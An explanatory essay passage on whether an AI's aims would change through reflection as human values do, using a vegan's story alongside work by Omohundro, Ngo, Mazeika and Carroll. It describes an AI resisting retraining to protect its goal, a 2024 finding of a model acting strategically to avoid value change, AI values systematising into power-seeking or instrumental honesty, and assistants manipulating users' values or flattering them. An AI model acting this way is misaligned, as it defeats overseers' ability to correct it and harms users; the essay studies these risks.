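Imagine an AI that wants to build a factory where a town now stands. Clearing the town is worth 5 to it, and building somewhere else is worth 3. Let p be its credence that clearing the town would make people suffer, and w the weight it gives to their suffering:

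EU(clear the town) = 5 − pw

EU(build elsewhere) = 3

The arithmetic is the same as for Marta's meals. Suppose the AI studies humans and its credence that they would suffer rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while w stays the same.

| Weight on human suffering | Clearing the town, before | Clearing the town, after | What the AI does after studying humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Clears the town |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | Clears the town |
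| 6 | 3.8 | 0.2 | Builds elsewhere |

On the fixed-objective account, Marta was like the AI in the last row. She already cared about suffering and only had to learn that pigs suffer. The AI in the first row could become the world's leading expert on human pain and still clear the town without any error in reasoning. If this account is right about all vegans, their example shows what reflection does for someone who already cares about suffering. It gives us no reason to expect that an AI without that concern would acquire it by thinking.

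That sounds alarming only if the AI starts without the concern. If training had given the concern a weight of 6, a fixed objective would be good news. The more the AI learned about people, the more carefully it would treat them, and it would have a reason to resist any change that would make it care less. On the fixed-objective account, how the AI treats people depends on the aims it starts with, and we can't infer those from vegans.

 

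Singer argues that moral concern widens through reasoning, and that this reasoning starts from a wish to justify oneself. An AI that needed nobody's approval might lack that wish, so it might not reason its way from indifference to caring.

On the changed-objective account, Marta's weight on suffering rose from 1 to 6. If an AI's aims can change in this way, it might start out indifferent to people and come to care about them. But its concern could also fall from 6 to 1, as it may for a vegan who goes back to meat without regret. Among humans, such changes seem to depend on emotions, friends, habits and how safe people feel, and nobody knows which of these have counterparts in AI. Human aims have not moved reliably in the animals' favour either. The share of vegans in Europe is rising slowly, but the number of animals killed worldwide is growing faster than the human population.

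Dale and Saad describe how evolutionary debunking arguments could move an AI in either direction. These arguments claim that natural selection gave people certain values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are correct. One such argument targets speciesism, the habit of favouring one's own species, and traces it to tribal instincts. An AI that accepted this argument might treat animals better, but it might also discard other values that come from the same instincts, perhaps including the importance of friends and family.

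| | The AI starts out caring about people | The AI starts out indifferent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection changes only its beliefs | It acts on its concern more effectively | It stays indifferent |
| Reflection can also change its aims | It may keep its concern, deepen it or lose it | It may come to care or stay indifferent |

The optimist's argument relies on the top-left cell of this table and the pessimist's on the top-right cell. These cells differ only in how the AI starts out. In the bottom row, the outcome also depends on what causes the AI's aims to change. Establishing how Marta became vegan would at most tell us which row humans belong in, and an AI might belong in the other.

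Even an AI that starts out caring about people may have only a vague idea of what that involves, just as Marta's old objection to cruelty may not have settled what she should eat. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of caring in the wrong way are mostly different specifications of one vague aim, to give people what they want. People's other values usually keep them from specifying such an aim bizarrely, and an AI that had learned human concepts without the accompanying values would be less constrained.

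Timing also matters, because moral change can help a group only while some of its members are alive. People have killed pigs for thousands of years, but pigs still exist, so Marta can choose to spare them. Britain turned against the slave trade after taking part in it for generations, and many of the people it had enslaved lived to be freed. If an AI killed everyone and came to care about humans a century later, it would be too late to help them. For people to benefit, the AI would have to care about them, or reliably follow rules that protect them, before it could do without them.

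## Would an AI revise its aims as people do?

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI would try to keep whatever aims it had. Anyone who hopes that a misaligned AI would come to care about people has to answer this well-known argument.

Imagine an AI whose only objective is to get bridges built, and whose developers plan to retrain it to care about tunnels instead. If it keeps its objective, it will build 100 bridges. If they retrain it, it will build 10 bridges and 90 tunnels. It has to compare these futures by the objective it has now, which gives tunnels no value:

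u(keep the objective) = 100

u(accept retraining) = 10

The AI therefore has a reason to resist retraining, and should be willing to give up as many as 90 bridges to prevent it. It would accept retraining only if somebody promised to build more than 90 extra bridges in return. Keeping its objective is a good way to get bridges, so it has a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear change. Almost any other objective would give it a similar reason.

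### People who welcome arguments

Many people don't protect their aims like this. They read moral philosophy or argue with friends about ethics, knowing that they may end up caring about something new. In the online essay *alignment works both ways*, the German novelist Karl von Wendt asks what would happen if an AI changed our values to match its own. In the discussion that followed, he said that his son had persuaded him to become almost vegan, and that this had changed his values as well as his diet.

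One reader thought it made no sense to want one's values to change. To this reader, a person with different values would be somebody else in the same body, and the reader would refuse to open a blog post likely to have that effect. Being argued into a new value seemed no better than being hypnotised into it, since the changed person would approve of it either way. The reader supposed that von Wendt had always objected to suffering and death and, by changing diet, had merely begun to act on that objection.

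Von Wendt answered that a person's values form a set, and that someone who discovers that one of them fits badly with the rest may be glad to replace it. In time the whole set may change. Suppose someone has five values, and every few years replaces the one that fits worst with the other four. She can justify each replacement by most of the values she holds at the time. After five replacements she may have none of her original values, and her younger self might have been appalled. An agent that maximised a fixed function would foresee this outcome and refuse the first replacement.

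A defender of the fixed objective could say that she always wanted values that fit together, but that wish doesn't determine which values she adopts, since caring only about bridges would also satisfy it. To explain why von Wendt came to care more about animals, one has to mention his other values, and he says those have changed.

### Why an AI would have one fixed aim

In 2022, a participant in online discussions of AI asked why so many people expected an advanced AI to have a single fixed aim when humans don't have one. Omohundro's argument doesn't answer that question, because it starts with an agent that already has a single fixed aim.

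One reply is that unstable aims tend to become stable. While an AI's aims are drifting, they may at some point take a form that the AI acts to protect, and then the drifting stops. If the chance of this is 5% in each round of training or self-modification, the probability that it has happened after n rounds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% after 10 rounds and 92% after 50. The 5% is invented, but any constant chance above zero gives a probability that approaches 1. The reply does assume that the AI can control its own development, which humans can do only to a small extent. It also leaves open what kind of aim becomes stable. An AI that valued being open to argument would have a reason to protect its openness, and its other aims could then go on changing.

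Others object that systems that strongly optimise for a single target do badly. A school that cares only about exam results stops teaching whatever isn't in the exam, and an AI that pursued one measure of success might likewise fail at everything the measure left out. Training would then favour systems with several aims that keep each other in check. This seems a good reason to expect a mixture of aims in the AI systems that developers build, but a weaker reason to expect the mixture to last, because a clever system with one long-term aim could see that it had to do well at other things for the time being.

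According to another participant, any system with many values will need something like moral philosophy. Training strengthens the values that helped the system in the situations it met. In a new kind of situation, those values may conflict or provide no guidance, so the system looks for a further value that resolves the situation while changing the old ones as little as possible. For example, a person who has learned to be kind and not to steal may wonder which charity to support. She could decide using utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible, but it also implies that she should steal when that would do more good. She can amend the theory, use it only for choosing charities, or reject it.

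A critic replied that people reason like this because evolution gave them instincts for following norms and for challenging them. An AI without these instincts might extend its values in a way we would consider terrible and never notice a problem. The first participant thought the method was simple enough for many kinds of mind to discover, but agreed that an AI that valued only paperclips would use it to work out what makes a perfect paperclip.

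### From pets to all animals

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes one way values could change without anyone setting out to change them. In value systematisation, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's. Much as a new theory has to fit the data, a new value has to preserve enough of what the agent already cared about. Ngo calls this requirement conservatism and thinks agents trade it off against simplicity. One of his examples is concern for the people around us growing into concern for a much wider circle.

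Suppose that Marta's concern for animals began with pets. She had six rules, about chained dogs, hungry cats, cramped hutches and so on, which together told her what to think about 20 situations she had met. She now considers replacing all six with the principle that any animal's suffering is bad. It agrees with 16 of her 20 judgements. It disagrees with the others, which include her view that poisoning rats is fine and that her own dog's comfort comes before a stray's. Let k be how much she minds each additional rule, and score each option like this:

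Score = old judgements kept − k × number of rules

| | Judgements kept | Rules | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her six rules about pets | 20 | 6 | 17 | 14 |
| One principle about all animals | 16 | 1 | 15.5 | 15 |

She adopts the principle if k is above 0.8. The formula is only an illustration of Ngo's trade-off. A principle about pets alone would keep more of her judgements, but it is less simple than it looks, because a rabbit can be a pet in one house and food in another. Ngo points out that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world. Someone who has always divided animals into pets and livestock may find it natural to adopt a principle that covers only pets.

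In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a critic asked why anyone would make this change. The critic argued that caring about dogs, cats and rabbits gives Marta no reason to care, for its own sake, about a principle that covers all three. She might use the principle as a shortcut, but she should keep checking it against what she really values. The critic thought people forget to check, and so drift towards broader values by mistake. Ngo replied that the old values were never well defined. Someone with a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, or even to say what counts as a lie, until she finds a broader value that settles these questions.

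Both could be right about different parts of Marta's change. In cases her six rules did not cover, such as a neighbour's hens, the principle made an old concern more definite. But she had a settled view about rats, and the principle reversed it. If she would still care about rats after someone persuaded her that the principle was muddled, she has a new fundamental preference.

Experience can also make values less systematic. Another participant compared moral skill to chess, where experts' rules accumulate exceptions. Ngo himself describes the opposite of systematisation, in which broad values become narrower. For example, someone who wanted to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause. He also notes that people feel little need to systematise their taste in food, so morality may not be typical of how minds treat their preferences.

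### How the same process could make an AI dangerous

Ngo expects advanced AI systems to begin with a mixture of values. People approve of some, such as honesty and obedience. Others, such as curiosity and wanting access to more tools, are welcome only in some situations. Training might also accidentally reward a few bad ones, such as appearing trustworthy whether or not the system deserves trust. At first the mixture should be fairly safe, because seizing power would conflict with too many of these values.

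The danger comes if the AI then finds a simpler aim that covers several of its existing ones. Curiosity, access to tools and a habit of stockpiling resources are all special cases of gaining power over the world. Human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might become benevolence towards agents in general, which could give humans a small share if there were many more AI agents than people. Similarly, Marta's principle grew out of her love for her dog, but if she followed it strictly she would have to give him up to save two strays.

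Such a change might not show in the AI's behaviour for a long time. An AI that used to value honesty for its own sake could come to value it only as a way to keep people's trust, and would then stop being honest when it no longer needed that trust. The change could also come late. Ngo compares it to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

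Ngo doesn't think the process has to end badly. An AI that valued obedience and human morality might settle on doing what people would want in some ideal setting. He also expects AI systems to be more conservative than humans, because they have more room for complicated values and so less need to simplify them. An AI that cared about its present values would hesitate to swap them for something unrecognisable. Ngo agrees that his account is very speculative, and we would need evidence about real systems to tell whether their values are becoming simpler.

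### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of them pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They put each question in both orders and worked out how often a model chose each outcome. They then looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers, using the formula

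P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x averages 2 and y averages 1, and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models get larger, and they report cases in which a model valued itself more than humans.

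A utility function that fits a list of choices may predict the next choice poorly, as Marta's two-line function showed. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raised the same worry and tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. They took statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. They then counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome got better.

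| OpenAI model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, which counts against the idea that consistency grows steadily with size. Models of every size did better when they were allowed to reason before answering.

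The test is strict in that a model fails if it chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, even if everything else is in order. But it is lenient in that a model passes if it never chooses any of the seven, since its preference then never falls. Other AI models wrote the versions and checked their order, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Still, seven different numbers in random order would rise steadily only once in 5,040 tries, so these models' preferences are far from random, though they are also far from what one would expect of an agent that maximises a fixed function.

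*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and those they express in long ones. The other two studies used forced choices between two options, so they may reveal little about how a model would weigh the same values in a long piece of work.

There is less evidence on whether a model's preferences survive further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to reflect the values of a citizen assembly and found that its political biases shrank, even in situations the training had not covered. Developers can therefore change a model's preferences fairly broadly, at least for now. But the model did not reflect on its old values and reject them, so the change was more like an upbringing than like Marta's evening of thought about pigs. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that a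 model sometimes acted strategically to keep training from changing its values, which included concern for animals.

That finding fits Omohundro's argument, although the other results suggest that language models don't have a single function to protect. An agent may, as people often do, defend a firmly held value even if many of its other preferences are muddled. Someone who wants AI to treat animals well might be glad that a model defended its concern for animals, but the same resistance would make it harder to correct a model with worse values.

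### Serving people whose values change

Whether or not an AI's own aims change, developers have to decide what it should do when the aims of the person it serves change, especially if the AI can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her a burger, so the assistant can't follow both requests.

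Most methods for training AI to serve people assume a single fixed reward function, which gives each of the AI's actions a score. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can alter. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the AI's actions, and the person judges each of them by her state of mind at the time, the total is

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI's total is −100 after one theory, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises this total will therefore convert Bob if it expects to deal with him at least three times, although he would have objected at the start.

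The same thing could happen to Marta. As a vegan, she values a plant meal at 3 and a meat meal at 0.2. Suppose an assistant orders her dinners and chooses what she reads. A series of articles making light of animal suffering would annoy her, which subtracts 12 in total, but would lower the weight she gives to animal suffering from 6 to 1, so that she valued a meat meal at 4.2 again. Over 30 dinners, what the assistant does depends on whether it tries to satisfy the values she has now or the ones she would have after reading the articles.

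| Values the assistant goes by | Leave her vegan | Change her and serve meat | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each dinner | 90 | 114 | Changes her |
| Those she ends up with | 90 | 126, if she no longer minds the articles | Changes her |
| Those she starts with | 90 | −6 | Leaves her alone |

If the assistant goes by the values she has at the time, it gains from changing her as soon as it expects to serve her more than ten dinners. This calculation assumes, as Pettigrew's method did, that one scale fits both sets of values. Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing systems are close to the first two rows. Video recommenders count clicks as they happen. Chatbots learn from people who compare finished answers, which gives the chatbots an incentive to flatter those people or hide mistakes from them.

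Going by a person's starting values can stop them from ever changing for the better, even though it looks safer. An assistant that had served Marta when she still gave animal suffering a weight of 1 would have kept documentaries about farms away from her, because by her values at the time 30 meat dinners were worth 126 and 30 plant dinners only 90. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can even push people away from the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he knows it won't make him happy. An AI that goes by this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps him at it after he comes to hate the life of a poet.

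Making an AI plan only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first conspiracy theory carries an immediate penalty of 100. But it wouldn't prevent all harmful influence. A misleading headline gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so only an AI that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each. The most cautious permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. For Bob, this rule permits only doing nothing. They add that including the person's state of mind in the description of the world doesn't settle which state of mind to judge by. Broome said much the same about the causes of preference.

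The model has a further difficulty with moral change because it treats beliefs as well as preferences as part of a state of mind, so telling someone the truth counts as influence. In the learning version of her story, Marta wanted to know whether animals suffer. But an assistant that knew they do, and judged her dinners by her uninformed state of mind, would keep the truth from her, because in that state she valued meat at 3.8 and plants at only 3. To serve her well, it would have to distinguish her aims from her beliefs, which has been hard to do from the outside.

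### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

One proposal from online discussions is to judge a change of values by how it came about instead of by where it leads. Suppose three people used to find jazz boring and now love it. The first suspected that he was missing something and went to concerts for weeks until he began to hear it. The second joined a jazz-worshipping cult that used drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third never looked for jazz but became obsessed after a video site kept recommending it. The first change seems legitimate and the second doesn't, although both people ended up with the same taste. The proposed difference is how far the person directed the process and whether he could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, which puts the third case between the other two.

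By this standard, Marta's Saturdays at the animal sanctuary were legitimate, and the Riverside classes mostly were too. The teachers chose the topic, but students could argue back and were free to keep eating meat. The way the assistant wore down Marta's concern for pigs was not legitimate, because she never agreed to it and would have stopped it if she had known. If the assistant had told her what it was doing and let her refuse, its influence might have been legitimate, even if she had ended up eating meat.

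The standard has drawbacks. Its proponent accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. It also handles some voluntary changes badly. A commenter imagined a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so a series of free choices could turn a decent person into a terrible one. She could sign a contract that stopped her later self from taking more, but that would remove her later self's ability to change course, which the standard is supposed to guarantee.

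Von Wendt is concerned with a much larger change. People usually think of alignment as making an AI's goals match ours, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could instead change our goals to match its own. In the short story that opens his essay, the last human gladly gives up his life so that a machine he worships can fill the universe with paperclips. Von Wendt shows that people can come to hold beliefs nearly as strange by citing the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997, expecting to become extraterrestrial beings. He remarks that an AI that changed our goals in this way would by definition not be misaligned. That follows if alignment means only that the AI and humanity have the same goals. In the sense used so far, the AI would still be misaligned, because its makers had intended something else.

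Von Wendt's son also changed his father's values by persuasion when he argued for a vegan diet, and an AI could have used the same arguments. Under the proposal about legitimacy, it would matter whether von Wendt could check the arguments and walk away. He could do both with his son. If an AI were much better at persuasion than any human, he might never want to walk away, even if he were free to.

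Fixing people's present values would stop an AI from changing them, but von Wendt rejects that too. He doesn't share the values that Germans held 80 or 300 years ago, and he wants people to remain able to make moral progress, for example by accepting animal rights. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, similarly warns that static objectives could build today's limitations into more capable systems. An AI that served the values of Bristol merchants in 1750 and kept those values from changing would have helped the merchants defend the slave trade. Von Wendt's answer is that we shouldn't build an AI clever and convincing enough to make us wish we were paperclips. But even a video recommender optimised only for the next click can already change what people want.
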